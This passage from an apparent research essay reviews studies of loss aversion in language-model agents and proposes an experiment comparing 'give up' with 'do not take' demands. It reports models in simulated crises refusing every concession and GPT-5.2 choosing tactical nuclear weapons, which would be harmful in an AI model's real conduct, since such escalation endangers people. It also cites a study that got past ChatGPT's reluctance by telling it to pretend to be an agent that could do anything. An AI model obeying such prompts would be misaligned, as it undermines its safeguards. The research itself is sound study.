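No model chose any of the eight concessions, even the smallest. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Oesterheld and colleagues had noticed a similar tendency in some models.

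This stubbornness could come from a reference point, but the models had other reasons to hold out in these games. In one scenario, a declining power was told that backing down would set off challenges around the world, and Claude gave this kind of reason when it escalated. An agent with state utilities would also hold out if it expected one concession to invite more demands. In another scenario, whoever held more territory at the deadline won everything, so a concession could lose the whole game.

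The deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. Chen's agent, which had no reference point, gambled near ruin for a similar reason.

Some of the threats were demands that the opponent stop advancing, while others were part of an effort to restore earlier borders. Payne published the full results, so someone could sort the threats into deterrent and compellent ones and compare the responses. But a side that holds more territory is usually also winning, so we couldn't tell whether it resisted because of what it held or because it was winning.

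### Why do the results differ?

The way a question is asked can change the results even when the amounts stay the same. Marks and Vollberg offered models bets and also asked them to rate how a win or a loss would feel, from −50 to 50. When each question came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses overall, and the ninth did so for larger amounts. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about 50 and large losses at only about −26. When two of the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. One no longer rated gains more intensely than losses, and the other rated losses more intensely. The ratings didn't reliably explain the models' bets better than the amounts of money did, so studying a model's ratings can lead to the opposite conclusion from studying its bets.

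Human text in the training data probably matters too. An older version of Llama trained only to predict text also rated gains more intensely than losses, so this asymmetry doesn't seem to come entirely from later training. Models can also copy human behavior without understanding what it means. Yechiam and Tarabeih described two imaginary currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana, and told models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would prefer the larger amount in either currency, but the models took this as a preference for Tenits and became more willing to accept a sure payment in them. The effect was smaller but still present when accepting meant giving up half the expected value.

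The stakes in the pricing and betting studies are hypothetical. A model told that it has just been given a mug doesn't receive one, so it loses nothing by naming a low price. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) found ChatGPT reluctant to make financial judgments, so it told the model to pretend to be an agent that could do anything and to take the perspective of a coin collector. The answers may therefore reflect how the model imagines collectors more than what it would do with something in its own account.

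Models also differ in how they reach a decision. Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering have more consistent preferences and follow expected value more closely. But Payne found that o3 often calculated that the options he gave it were equal, then chose according to the story anyway. For some models, estimating λ may not make sense. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory matched the risky choices of Gemma-2-9B. A λ fitted to such a model's answers may not predict its later choices.

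### How to test giving up against not taking

None of the experiments above compares an agent told to give something up with one told not to take it, while keeping everything else the same. The running example shows how to make this comparison.

Suppose a language-model agent manages a simulated workshop, where G is a generator and the harm is a break-in. The tester first has to find out how much the agent values each, by letting it choose between them and various sums of money before it has either. If G is worth 10 to the agent and the break-in −20, an agent with state utilities should have a threshold of 1/2. The tester could instead assign these values and tell the agent to maximize points, but a capable model might then just calculate the answer, as GPT-4o and o3 did with Payne's equations.

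The agent then receives a demand. In half the trials it already has the generator, and in the other half the generator is available to take. The tester tells the agent the chance of a break-in if it refuses, and varies this chance from 5 to 95 percent. A random draw decides whether the break-in happens, nobody learns how the agent answered, and there are no later demands. These conditions remove reputation and bargaining as reasons to refuse.

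The tester should also vary what happens if the agent does nothing. In half the trials of each kind, doing nothing means complying. For instance, a truck will collect the generator unless the agent cancels the pickup. If the threshold changes with possession, the agent has an endowment effect. If it changes with the default, the agent has omission bias or something like an inaction baseline. Of the loss-only penalties discussed earlier, the one with the starting-state baseline would make the threshold change only with possession, and the one with the inaction baseline would make it change only with the default.

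A measured gap can be used to estimate λ. For example, if the agent gives in to "give up the generator" above 0.5 and to "do not take the generator" above 0.3, then 1/(2λ) = 0.3, so λ is about 1.7.

A tester needs nearly 400 trials of each kind to distinguish a compliance rate of 50 percent from one of 60 percent with reasonable confidence. The trials should use many different stories and wordings, since repeating one prompt 400 times would mostly measure the effect of that prompt. In some stories, the generator should be a spare the agent can easily do without, since the agent might otherwise refuse because losing its only generator would be ruinous.

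A version with reinforcement-learning agents could test whether training creates the possession habit described earlier. The tester would reward all the agents only for final states. Half would train against threateners who usually punish taking but rarely punish keeping, and half against threateners who treat the two alike. Both groups would then face threateners who carry out 30 percent of all their threats, and the tester would tell the agents this rate. If only the first group answered the two demands differently, the difference would have come from training, because both groups had the same reward.
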